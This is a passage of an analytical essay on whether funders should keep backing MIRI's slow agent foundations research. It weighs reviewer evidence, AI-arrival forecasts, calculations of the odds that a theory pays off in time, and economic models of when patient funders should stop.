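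MIRI's warning removes some evidence against the programme but adds none in its favour, since a group that had made no progress could give the same warning. A funder who accepts the warning needs another test, and Open Philanthropy said it saw no compelling alternative beyond the long conversations it was already having.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, gave another reason to discount the reviewers' impressions in comments that Soares published with his reply. He argued that techniques people can use in a safe AI will probably have very simple cores, and that a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem would think the solution obvious. The Hawk-Dove game supports his argument, since it needs only school algebra but took biologists decades to find. So the time a graduate student would need to prove a theorem is a poor measure of its value. But many results are simple because there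 is little in them, and outsiders can't use Yudkowsky's argument to tell these from the valuable ones.

The reviewers' detailed objections are better evidence than their grades, because anyone can check them. Soares had written that he would be quite surprised if anybody called *Asymptotic Convergence* incorrect, apart from typographical errors. One outside reviewer found several problems in the proofs and concluded that the results could not be established as written but could probably be repaired. Soares conceded that one proof was a bit lax, and Taylor published clarifications.

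An internal reviewer's more basic objection was that a system could meet the standard in *Inductive Coherence* and still be certain of something it had not proved, as long as it would correct itself with more computing time. The paper's guarantee therefore gives little assurance about a system that has to act before it makes that correction. Soares replied that the aim was to fill basic gaps in people's understanding of good reasoning, not to achieve perfection. He thereby defended the paper as deconfusion but conceded that the guarantee would not make a real system safe.

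MIRI's secrecy also affected the reviews. One reviewer doubted that *Asymptotic Convergence* would lead to significant future work. MIRI (2016) acknowledged that the reviews were generally negative but replied that this paper and *Inductive Coherence* had led directly to logical induction. The outside reviewers could not have known this because logical induction was still confidential. They also judged the two papers separately, whereas MIRI thought the papers were interesting mainly for how they fitted together.

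### The 2017 grant and Dewey's estimate

In 2016 Open Philanthropy said it might increase its support if a stronger case for the research emerged. The next year it recommended $3.75 million for MIRI over three years, two and a half times as much per year as the first grant. It gave as a main reason one very positive review of logical induction, by a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and generally regarded in the field as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone comparably qualified who was as enthusiastic. It had also made more grants in the area, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement of MIRI.

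Giving this much weight to one reader makes some sense if even good work rarely gets favourable reviews. But the weight should depend on how many equally qualified people read the same result. If ten read it independently and exactly one was enthusiastic, then with the invented figures above, the chance that the work was real progress would fall slightly, from 30% to 27%, instead of rising to 63%. Open Philanthropy was more cautious than the size of the grant suggests. Its advisors' opinions on balance still left it sceptical, but it was now more confident that MIRI's research had some chance of being extremely valuable. The grant was for general support and meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget, so it was not all for agent foundations.

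Dewey published his own assessment of highly reliable agent design in 2017. He estimated that if the research became highly mature and people did relatively little other work on alignment, it would have about a 20% chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned AI around the time that advanced AI first became possible. He lowered this to about 10% after allowing for other research, especially on training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Both figures assume that agent foundations matures, so if the chance of that were one in three, the 10% would become about 3%.

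His main reason was that he knew of no case in which a complete formal description of an AI system had helped anyone find or fix a problem in a real one. The nearest examples were Solomonoff's theory of inference and AIXI, Hutter's theory of an ideal agent based on it, and neither seemed to have been applicable. Soares replied that AIXI mostly combined ideas AI researchers were already using. He preferred to compare MIRI's research with the basic theory of Shannon, Turing and Bayes. Those are three of the greatest successes of theory in computing, so they show that such theory can be useful, but they give little evidence of how often it succeeds.

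Dewey also noted that the research had won fewer advocates among AI researchers than he would expect if it were very promising. He did not think this proved the research unpromising. Conversations with a few philosophers who had studied MIRI's decision theory seriously had left him fairly sure that it was a significant advance, even though it had few supporters among professional philosophers. He was less willing to discount the lack of support for the rest of the work, because he had discussed it at length with Open Philanthropy's advisors and thought they understood it.

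Despite his low estimate, Dewey wanted some of the research to continue, because few other funders would support it and thoughtful people at MIRI were much more optimistic than he was. He thought MIRI was about the right size to keep producing evidence of whether its approach could work, and was ambivalent about funding its growth. He expected that attempts to apply such theories to real systems were most likely to change his mind. The Google paper is a small step towards such an application. It extends AIXI and discusses what the theory implies for current AI models, but it doesn't use the theory to fix a fault in one.

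### The dispute over experiments

In 2017 Dewey asked for contact with real systems, and people in the field still disagree about whether agent foundations needs it. Altair wrote in 2025 that being asked about experiments felt like being asked why he had not soldered up a prototype. He could imagine experiments that sounded relevant, but thought he would run them only as a formality. The powerful agents he wants to understand do not exist yet, so nobody can experiment on them. He thinks researchers already have enough information about agents but have failed to understand it.

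His anonymous critic answered that weaker agents do exist. Researchers can question today's AI models cheaply and repeatedly, and they can observe human beings. If a theory of agency doesn't help us understand either, the critic saw little reason to trust it about the first very powerful systems. Soares himself has predicted that those systems will by default be untidy, with no clearly separate goal. The critic also thought Altair did lack some data. People behave like ideal agents in some ways and not in others, and researchers have to observe AI systems to find out how far they do the same.

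Part of the disagreement comes from treating a standard of good reasoning as a description of how systems actually reason. An AI model that gives inconsistent probabilities for the digits of π does not refute logical induction, just as a poor chess player does not refute Shannon's account of ideal play. Soares wrote in 2016 that real systems will rely on shortcuts, but that a shortcut that approximates something unworkable probably won't work well either. So theorists can reasonably study the ideal before anyone has built a system that comes close to it.

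But the critic is right about the claim that the ideal will help people understand real systems. Evidence from those systems can support or weaken that claim. Biologists, for example, had to discard their first game-theoretic model of digger wasps after testing it. Meulemans and colleagues point out that current AI agents based on large pretrained models, like the agents in their theory, already predict both their observations and their own actions. Researchers could therefore start by having such a model play the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself and against increasingly different models, to see whether it cooperates less as the opponent becomes less similar. If it didn't, the theorems would still hold, but the result would be evidence that they describe that model badly.

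### The same age in three fields

Agent foundations is now about as old as game theory was in 1956, but its early signs of usefulness are much weaker. Nobody relies on it the way military researchers relied on game theory by then. AI companies have had money and a strong interest in making their systems reliable, so a lack of potential customers doesn't explain the difference. MIRI never expected engineers to use the results directly, so the programme has lacked the kind of evidence that practical use gave game theory.

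Agent foundations more closely resembles algorithmic complexity in 1976, which had little practical use but had produced a definition of random sequences and attracted a few outside mathematicians. Similarly, agent foundations has produced a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's grain of truth problem, and a Google team has extended part of the theory. These developments came more slowly, however. Martin-Löf published his definition of random sequences a year after Kolmogorov's paper, whereas the full solution to the grain of truth problem came ten years after reflective oracles were introduced. Agent foundations also has nothing comparable to the three independent discoveries of algorithmic complexity.

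The Google paper is an early sign that reflective oracles may prove useful, but it is much weaker evidence for logical induction or functional decision theory, which other researchers would have to take up separately.

Agent foundations does better when judged by whether it has produced results that others can check. But a sound theorem helps only where its assumptions hold, as with catastrophe theory. The 2016 reviewers complained that MIRI's theorems assumed far more computing time than any real system will have. To answer them, someone would have to show what the theorems imply about a reasoner that must stop computing and act.

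## Whether slow theory can pay off before advanced AI arrives

A formalism can prove useful and still come too late for the purpose it was developed for. Game theory gave biologists a good explanation of animal fights in 1973, which would have been too late if they had needed one by 1960. Agent foundations has a similar deadline, because its researchers want to know how to align advanced AI before anyone builds it. A funder who cares about alignment therefore has to ask how likely the theory is to become useful by then, as well as whether it ever will.

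### How the deadline changed MIRI's plans

In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Nate Soares wrote that one of its projects had "largely failed", and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. The project, which was separate from agent foundations, was a mostly private line of research begun in 2017. It looked for practical ways to build alignable AI without relying on the usual machine-learning methods. Soares didn't know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong, but he gave slowness as part of the reason for stopping. He wrote that alignment researchers were "working under a deadline" and that those whose work was going too slowly should switch to something with a real chance of shaping the first systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches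 people across most intellectual work.

In the same update, MIRI was more positive about theory and considered two new formalisms its most interesting public work of the year. In Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, the boundary between an agent and its environment depends on how one divides up a situation, whereas in older models the boundary is given. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is about reasoning when the true state of the world may not be among the hypotheses the reasoner can consider.

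In MIRI's next strategy update, its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, put policy and public communication ahead of research for 2024. MIRI would continue some technical work, but had become more pessimistic about whether such work would "have time to bear fruit" unless governments gave researchers more time. In a poll in autumn 2023, most of its researchers had forecast when AGI would arrive. The median forecast was nine years away, or about 2032, and the mean was 14.6 years, partly because one person said 52 years. Harlan Stewart, who edits MIRI's newsletter, summarised the change by saying that MIRI had less hope of solving alignment in time and relatively more hope of an international agreement to hold back AI for a very long time.

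In June 2024, MIRI's newsletter announced that the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky had sponsored the team, but MIRI reported that they increasingly doubted this type of work would produce significant results "within the relevant timeframes". MIRI's leaders had considered changing the team's focus or making it an independent group with its own restricted funding under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided against both. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) wrote that the decision process had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. More than a month after losing his job, he had not found funding.

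Soares and Yudkowsky could reach this conclusion without thinking badly of the mathematics, and the newsletter described some of the team's work as "stellar". With the illustrative figures used earlier, a 20% initial chance of being fruitful and a mean lag of 30 years, the chance in mid-2024 of a first unplanned use before the median date in MIRI's poll, then eight years away, would have been about 3.6%. Open Philanthropy's advisors had raised a similar doubt in 2016, about whether the work could help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

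But Soares and Yudkowsky did not recommend other alignment research instead. MIRI's leaders were already pessimistic about most alignment proposals in 2020. By the next update, both men thought that people should not attempt technical alignment at their present level of ability, and should first find ways to make humans smarter. A funder who cites them as a reason to move money from theory to experiments leaves out this part of their view.

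Some people at MIRI disagreed with the new priorities. Lisa Thiergart, who managed its research, wrote in a note to the strategy update that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term. She suggested using MIRI's experience in agent foundations to produce theoretical frameworks that could support safety standards. Such frameworks could be useful before there is a complete theory of agency.

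### Reasons to continue despite the deadline

Defenders of mathematical research on AI safety reply that nobody knows how much time is left, and that short timelines make every approach to alignment less likely to succeed. The second point is true, but slow approaches lose a much larger share of their chance of success. Suppose a new experimental project has a 20% chance of working and a mean lag of two years. Cutting the time available from 24 years to two lowers its chance of working in time from 20% to about 13%. For a twelve-year-old formalism with a mean lag of 30 years, the same cut lowers the chance of a first use from 7.9% to 0.9%.

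They also argue that theory can help before it is finished. Machine-learning researchers now study some safety problems that theorists identified years earlier, and the theorists' arguments have influenced policy debates. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks only a complete theory is useful. It is a weaker argument for new theorems, since much of that influence came from stating problems clearly in ordinary language.

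A third argument is that deeper theory may not be needed until well after the first AI systems of roughly human ability arrive. People might keep those systems under control with practical methods and close oversight. They could then have another decade or two before much more capable systems made the theory necessary. How much time they would have depends on how quickly the more capable systems follow, and some forecasters now expect a gap of months.

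MIRI's withdrawal may also have persuaded people that the whole approach was doomed, even though some of the faults were MIRI's own. Its critics, including some who value agent foundations, think it paid too little attention to existing work in learning theory, complexity theory and control theory. If they are right, MIRI's slow progress is weaker evidence about what a better-run programme could do. But such a programme would have less time before advanced AI arrives than MIRI had.

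### Forecasts of different events

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publishes some of the best-known forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland estimated when an "automated coder" would arrive. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) clarified that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Brendan Halstead, giving his own forecast for the first time, put a 60% chance on an automated coder by January 2030.

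The group's forecasts changed sharply in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

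In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute instead asked a panel of AI experts and people with good forecasting records to forecast when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The institute defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour.

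| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027, without a slowdown |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, April–May 2026 | Panel agrees that AGI exists | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

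The 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving this century. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI had arrived, so the unconditional chance by 2050 is roughly 40%. Under the same condition, the experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039.

The deadline for agent foundations is the last time a theory could change how people build systems they might lose control of, and none of these events marks it exactly. Researchers could still use a theory after an automated coder arrived, but they might need it well before AI outperformed professionals in every office job at a reasonable price. So the deadline could fall between the dates in the table, which are far apart partly because the events are defined differently.

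The rest of the gap is real disagreement, and each side has a weakness. The November forecast relies heavily on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do, investigated the AI company Anthropic for 11 weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers.

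The forecasters also changed their minds quickly. In April, Kokotajlo expected the automated coder in 2028 and Lifland expected it in 2030. By November, both expected the more demanding milestone in 2027. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such forecasts overstate what AI can do in practice. He cites internal OpenAI data on the length of real tasks that its systems complete 80% of the time. That length grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

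The expert panel may have erred in the other direction. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% success. METR recorded a model at 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. The panel also answered six months before METR published its report on Anthropic. Neither forecast is reliable enough to plan around on its own.

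### What the time left does to the odds

The next table shows the chance that a twelve-year-old formalism will have its first unplanned use before each date, if it had a 20% chance of being fruitful at the start. The table uses the same exponential lags as before, counted from late 2026.

| Time left | Mean lag 10 years | Mean lag 30 years | Mean lag 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year (2027) | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
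| 2 years (2028) | 1.3% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| 4 years (2030) | 2.3% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 14 years (2040) | 5.3% | 5.4% | 3.5% |
| 24 years (2050) | 6.4% | 7.9% | 5.6% |

The time left before advanced AI arrives matters far more here than the assumed lag. Increasing the time left from two years to 24 multiplies the chance that a theory pays off in time by at least five in every column, while increasing the mean lag from 10 years to 30 always cuts that chance by less than half. A funder would therefore learn more from a better forecast of when advanced AI will arrive than from better historical evidence on how long mathematical theories take to prove useful.

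These figures cover unplanned uses, whereas agent foundations has a planned use, alignment, with a deadline. Its chance of helping in time could be higher than they suggest, because its researchers are aiming at alignment, or lower, because alignment is an unusually demanding use. The figures show how strongly a deadline affects slow research, but they are not estimates of success at alignment.

Someone unsure when advanced AI will arrive should work out a theory's chance of being used before each possible date, then average those chances. If the mean lag before first use is 30 years and advanced AI is equally likely to arrive in two years or 24, the average is (0.9% + 7.9%)/2, or 4.4%. Averaging the dates first gives 13 years and a chance of 5.0%, which is too high. About nine tenths of the 4.4% comes from the possibility that 24 years remain. If the two-year date is 90% likely, the total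 falls to 1.6%, but almost half of it still comes from the 24-year date.

A researcher can therefore think that advanced AI will probably arrive soon and still choose theoretical problems as if there were decades left, because the theory is most likely to succeed if there are. But the theory can't be anyone's whole plan. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, and equally bad if it has no fallback in case AI takes longer to arrive. By that standard, agent foundations alone is a bad plan because it needs too much time, though it could be part of a fallback.

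### Whether AI will shorten the lag

All the historical lags come from a time when people did the mathematics. AI systems have since become very good at some of it. In July 2025, when the research institute Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath test, the best system solved about 5% of the problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set in September 2026. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning too easy to measure further progress.

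AI has also started to produce new mathematics, beyond solving test problems with known answers. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Because the model is unreleased, outsiders can't run it to see how often it fails.

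Proving theorems is only one part of the lag between a formal theory and its use. People also have to find the right definitions and notice that the formalism solves a problem in another field. Biologists needed new definitions and a suitable puzzle, rather than more theorems, before they could use game theory. Algorithmic complexity had a good definition 15 years before Paul used it to prove a limit on computing time.

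The evidence from FrontierMath and the manuscripts mostly covers the first part. A Lean proof guarantees that a theorem follows from its definitions, but it can't show that a definition of agency describes anything people need to align. The closest evidence on choosing what to study comes from Halstead, who mentions preliminary results in which the AI model Opus 5 matched expert humans at "research taste", the ability to pick promising ideas, but only on tasks with verifiable answers. A model that has learned from papers in every field might be good at noticing a theory's uses in distant fields, since few people know two fields well, but solving hard test problems doesn't demonstrate that ability.

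Suppose a 30-year lag consists of five years of proving theorems, ten of finding definitions and 15 of noticing a use. If AI makes only the proving ten times faster, the lag falls to 25.5 years, and the chance of a first use in the next two years rises from 0.9% to 1.1%. If AI makes all three parts ten times faster, the lag falls to three years and the chance rises to 7.0%. However fast the work becomes, the chance can't exceed 14.4%, because AI cannot find a use for a formalism that has none, though it might help people invent a better one.

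METR found a similar pattern in AI research. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, yet the company's measured progress had only about doubled. The employees may have exaggerated, and the two figures cover different periods. But the gap is what we would expect if AI speeds up some parts of research much more than others.

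Using AI to speed up theory helps with alignment only if it speeds up theory more than it speeds up AI development. The same systems that could help theorists are also helping companies build more capable AI, and companies have far more people and computers with which to use them. If AI doubled the speed of both, theorists would need half as long to finish, but advanced AI would also arrive in half the time. AI might help theorists more than companies in a field where proofs are easy to check, but people would still have to judge the definitions, or trust an AI system to do so before they knew how to align it.

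### What a slowdown would add

The shortest forecasts assume that nobody slows AI development, so an agreement to slow it could make them wrong even if the forecasters reasoned correctly. In an interview reported by the Turkish newspaper Sözcü in *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, Kokotajlo describes a "Plan A" that would use global rules to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. If the mean lag is 30 years, that delay would raise the chance of a first use in time from 1.8% to 5.4%. A one-year delay, from 2027 to 2028, would add less than half a percentage point, so short pauses to fix security problems would barely help slow theory, though they may be worthwhile for other reasons.

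Governments and companies have not agreed on even a modest slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown in 2026. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. If the chance of a ten-year delay is one in five, the chance that a theory is first used before advanced AI arrives is about 2.5%, not 5.4%.

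The benefit would also depend on how many people used the extra time. We can repeat the calculation in researcher-years, assuming that other formalisms needed 300 on average and that about eight people keep working on agent foundations. The chance of a first use is then 1.4% by 2030 and 4.2% by 2040. If the field grew to 40 people for the ten years of the delay, the 2040 figure would rise to 10.3%. This assumes that five times as many researchers would make progress five times as fast, which is optimistic, particularly when a use also depends on outsiders. Still, a delay and a larger field together would help much more than either would alone.

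A slowdown in AI development could also hold back AI tools for mathematicians. But an agreement could restrict the training of more powerful systems while leaving existing ones in use, and those can already prove difficult theorems.

MIRI has proposed an international halt that would last longer than Plan A, with no fixed end date, until people understood advanced AI systems far better. Theorists could then take decades, as they did in the historical cases, and still finish before anyone built the systems they were worried about. Agent foundations research, which MIRI stopped employing people to do, would therefore gain the most from the halt.

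## How funders and researchers can decide about slow work

Funders of agent foundations can't count on a halt to AI development, so they have to choose how long to wait and what to ask for in the meantime. Researchers face a different choice because each has only one career. Economists have measured how patient funding affects science and worked out when a patient funder should give up, but they haven't done either for alignment theory.

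### What patience buys

The best evidence on working scientists comes from American biomedicine. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) with scientists on ordinary grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). HHMI, a private charity, funded people rather than projects, gave them five years at a time, and tolerated early failure. The NIH expected grantees to deliver what they had promised and was less forgiving at renewal.

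HHMI picks exceptional scientists, so comparing them with typical scientists would have been unfair. Azoulay and his co-authors instead compared them with scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers, weighted that group to resemble the HHMI group, and looked at how each group's output changed after the HHMI appointments. The HHMI investigators published 39% more papers than expected from the comparison, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published about a third more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. The increase in both hits and flops suggests that they were taking more risks, and not just that HHMI had spotted rising stars.

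HHMI also gave its investigators generous budgets and prestige, so patience may not explain the whole effect. The result is hard to apply to alignment theory, where a researcher can keep proving valid theorems about a definition that doesn't describe anything real. A biologist who tries something risky usually learns within a few years whether it worked, because either the experiment fails or other laboratories take up the work.

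Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, ran a laboratory experiment on patience, randomly assigning people to different terms. Each player ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds in a session of about an hour. A letter from the previous manager, who had never tried another location, described a decent strategy of selling sour, expensive green lemonade in the business district. The best strategy was to sell sweet, cheap pink lemonade at the school, but moving there paid off only if the player also changed the recipe and the price.

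| How players earned money | Share who ended at the school |
|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 40% |
| Half of the profits from the last ten rounds only | 80% |
| The same, but the game ends after ten rounds if profits are below 800 francs | 45% |
| The same threat, with 250 francs in compensation | 65% |

In the experiment, players who earned a share of all profits mostly fine-tuned the old strategy, because every failed experiment cost them money. Players on a fixed wage lost no pay when they failed, but they had little reason to work hard at finding something better. Only 55% of them kept careful records of what they had tried, compared with 82% of those paid for their results in the last ten rounds. Unconditional support for a decade resembles the fixed wage, and the experiment suggests that funders would do better to combine early freedom with a real reward for later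 results.

The threat of ending the game early removed nearly all the benefit of tolerating failure. Ederer and Manso point out that this depended on the threshold of 800 francs, which players could earn by following the old manager's advice. A theorist who must publish three papers a year to keep a grant is in a similar position, because three safe papers would meet the requirement.

Unlike alignment theorists, players in the game saw their profits after every round, and there was certainly a better strategy for them to find. Nobody knows whether a useful theory of agency exists. The finding also may not hold even in the lemonade-stand game. Researchers in China and Singapore registered a *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"* that began in March 2025, and the registry lists it as ongoing.

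### When a patient funder should stop

Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, worked out how long to tolerate failure in a simple case. A bandit is a slot machine, and theirs has two levers. The safe lever pays a known amount. The risky one is either worthless or pays large prizes at random times, so a single prize proves that it is good. With each period that passes without a prize, the player becomes less confident that the risky lever is good, and once her confidence falls below a certain level, she should switch to the safe lever permanently.

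Suppose the levers are two projects. Let *s* be the yearly value of the safe project and *g* the average yearly value of the risky one if it is good. Let μ be the funder's yearly discount rate multiplied by the average number of years a good project takes to produce a success. A lone funder should then stop when the chance that the risky project is good falls to

*p*\* = μ*s* / [(μ + 1)(*g* − *s*) + μ*s*].

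With the same illustrative figures as before, a 20% initial chance and an average wait of 30 years, a discount rate of 3% makes μ equal to 0.9. If a good project is worth ten times as much as the safe one, the funder should stop when the chance falls to 5%, after 47 years without a success. A funder who considered only the current year's expected return would stop at 10%, after 24 years. The first funder continues longer because she would also learn from a success that the project is worth funding from then on.

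| Value of a good risky project compared with the safe one | Chance at which to stop | Years of silence before stopping | Years if time may run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 19% | 2 | Never starts |
| 10 times | 5% | 47 | 31 |
| 30 times | 1.6% | 82 | 66 |

The last column adds a deadline by assuming a constant risk of 10% a year that advanced AI arrives and ends the value of both projects, which has the same effect as raising the discount rate from 3% to 13%. The deadline affects the decision less than the value of success does. After twelve years without success, the chance of success in this example is 14.4%, so a funder who thinks success would be worth ten times the alternative should continue, and one who thinks it would be worth three times should already have stopped. A funder who initially put the chance at 1% shouldn't have started in any of these cases. Funders who agree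 about the history of mathematics and about AI forecasts can therefore still reasonably make opposite decisions.

Even a funder who follows the rule will sometimes give up on a good project. In the ten-times case without a deadline, she abandons the 21% of good projects whose first success would have come after year 47.

Several funders can do better if they cooperate. Suppose three funders each run a project of the same kind, the projects are either all good or all worthless, and the funders share their results. Together, they should continue until the chance that the projects are good falls to 2.5%, because all three would learn what to fund from one success. They would reach that point in 23 years and abandon only 10% of the good projects. But each would prefer the others to pay. Keller and colleagues show that if the three act separately and all follow the same strategy, they give up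 at 5%, just as a lone funder would, and cut their spending before then. They do better by taking turns paying than by all cutting back at once.

Benkert and Letina (2025), in *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In their model, a search worth starting is worth continuing until it succeeds, though it may never succeed. Their example is the search for how malaria spreads. After Alphonse Laveran found the parasite in 1880, researchers could look for its means of transmission in soil, water, birds or mosquitoes. Finding nothing in the soil made success less likely overall but each remaining possibility more likely. Ronald Ross showed in 1897 that mosquitoes were responsible.

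A numerical example shows how this keeps a search going. Suppose there are 1,000 possible approaches to a problem and a 20% chance that exactly one of them works, which would be worth $100 million. Each approach then has a 0.02% chance of working, so trying it is worth $20,000. Costs start at about $10,000 and rise, with the *n*th approach costing $10,000 divided by 1 − *n*/1,000, so half the approaches cost $20,000 or less. A funder who plans one year at a time tries those 500, and all fail. The chance that any approach works has fallen from 20% to 11%, but each remaining approach now has a 0.022% chance, so trying it is worth $22,222. That makes another 50 worth trying. If those fail too, another five are.

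After that, the next approach costs slightly more than it is worth, and the search ends. In Benkert and Letina's model, the search continues forever because they assume an unlimited supply of approaches with tiny differences in cost, so another is always becoming worthwhile. They accept that the effort shrinks towards zero, so in practice this may differ little from stopping.

The two models differ in what a failure implies about the remaining work. The bandit model has a single project, so failure can only lower confidence in it. In the search model, at most one of many approaches can work, so when one fails, each of the others becomes more likely to succeed. Agent foundations has features of both. MIRI's researchers reached logical induction after two earlier methods proved incompatible, so those dead ends helped. But if idealised reasoners are the wrong way to study real AI systems, every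 failed topic counts against the rest. The bandit model is therefore better for deciding whether to fund the programme, and the search model for choosing among approaches within it.

Other economists had suggested setting an alarm clock to end projects that run too long. Benkert and Letina reply that an outsider may mistake a sensible response to failure for stubbornness, and that people should track how intensively researchers are working as well as whether they are still working. A funder who is losing confidence in agent foundations could reduce her support without ending it, for example by paying for two people instead of six.

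### Backing a project that nobody ranks first

The bandit model leaves out one reason for a field to keep working on a theory that is unlikely to succeed, which is that too many researchers may be working on the most promising one. The philosopher Philip Kitcher discussed this in "The Division of Cognitive Labor" (1990). If every scientist works on the theory most likely to succeed, the last few to join add very little, and some of them would help more by working on a less likely one.

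Suppose a field has $5 million to spend on a problem with two possible solutions. Method A has a 60% chance of being sound and method B a 20% chance, independently of each other. If a method is sound, each million spent on it has a 50% chance of making it work, so $1 million gives B a 10% chance of success and $2 million gives it a 15% chance.

| Spent on A | Spent on B | Chance that at least one works |
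|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $0 | 58.1% |
| $4 million | $1 million | 60.6% |
| $3 million | $2 million | 59.6% |

The fifth million adds only 1.9 percentage points if it goes to A, but 4.4 if it goes to B. Yet five funders with a million each would all correctly name A as the more promising method. If each funds A for that reason, the field ends up in the top row.

This argument justifies only some long shots, and a field with more money can reasonably fund less likely ones. With a budget of $5 million, B deserves the last million only if its chance of being sound is above about 9%. With $8 million, the threshold is about 1%, because extra money adds less to A by then. The argument also requires the two methods to be different enough that one could fail without the other, so funding a second version of A under a new name would gain little.

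Kitcher thought that ambition might spread scientists across projects better than a pure love of truth would, since a scientist who wants credit for a discovery has a reason to avoid a crowded field. In "The Role of the Priority Rule in Science" (2003), Michael Strevens made a similar case for giving all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first, because this pushes scientists towards work where their own contribution makes a difference. Funders can reason the same way by asking what their money adds instead of which project is best. Daniel Dewey's case for continuing some of MIRI's research relied partly on this kind of reasoning.

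### Checks with dates

A funder who decides to continue should write down in advance what would change her mind. If she makes a four-year grant in January 2027, for example, she might agree on the four checks below. Like other early signs, these are good evidence only if an unproductive programme would rarely pass them, so she should consider how easily a programme could fake each one.

| Check | Date |
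|---|---|
| A prediction about existing AI systems, registered in advance, comes true | End of 2027 |
| Two of the programme's theories combine to prove something that neither could prove alone | End of 2028 |
| The programme answers an open question from its own agenda, as worded in 2027 | End of 2029 |
| Outsiders use a result without payment or prompting | End of 2030 |

The prediction comes first because it takes little work to test and because some forecasters expect advanced AI within a year or so. For example, researchers might predict that an AI model will cooperate less in the prisoner's dilemma as its opponent becomes less like it. That result could mislead, because the model might have picked up the behaviour from the large amount of human writing about when to cooperate, without reasoning as the theory describes. Researchers can fake this check by predicting results they have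 already seen, or by testing twenty predictions and reporting only the one that came true. Faking it is hard if they publish every prediction beforehand and somebody else runs the tests.

Combining theories would show that researchers are getting closer to an account of a single agent. For example, a theory of logical uncertainty might fill a gap in functional decision theory. This check is the easiest to fake, because the researchers write the definitions and can always join two theories by putting them in the same notation. So the combined theory should have to prove something new, and someone outside the programme should judge whether that result matters.

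Answering an old question is harder to fake, but the question may be unimportant, and researchers may be tempted to answer an easier version of it. The best protection against that substitution is to use questions that outsiders posed, like the grain of truth problem from game theory. An answer can also turn out to be incomplete, as the first solution to that problem was, so this check should require an independent proof or a computer-verified one.

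Use by outsiders comes last because other people need time to learn a theory. It is also the hardest check to fake if the funder is strict about who counts as an outsider. Citations and borrowed vocabulary should not count, since general system theory had plenty of both. A useful test is whether the outsiders' result would fail without the borrowed one. A programme can still arrange a friendly use by paying for workshops and collaborations. Some uses, like the Google team's use of reflective oracles, are also hard to classify. The check can also miss a good theory that is little known, as algorithmic complexity was in 1976.

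The lemonade experiment suggests a way to keep such checks from making researchers too cautious. Players explored more when early failure carried no penalty and when those who lost their position got some compensation. A missed check in the first two years could lower a funder's confidence without ending the grant, and she could promise the team a year's salary if she ends it later. That salary would also give the researchers time to write up what they know.

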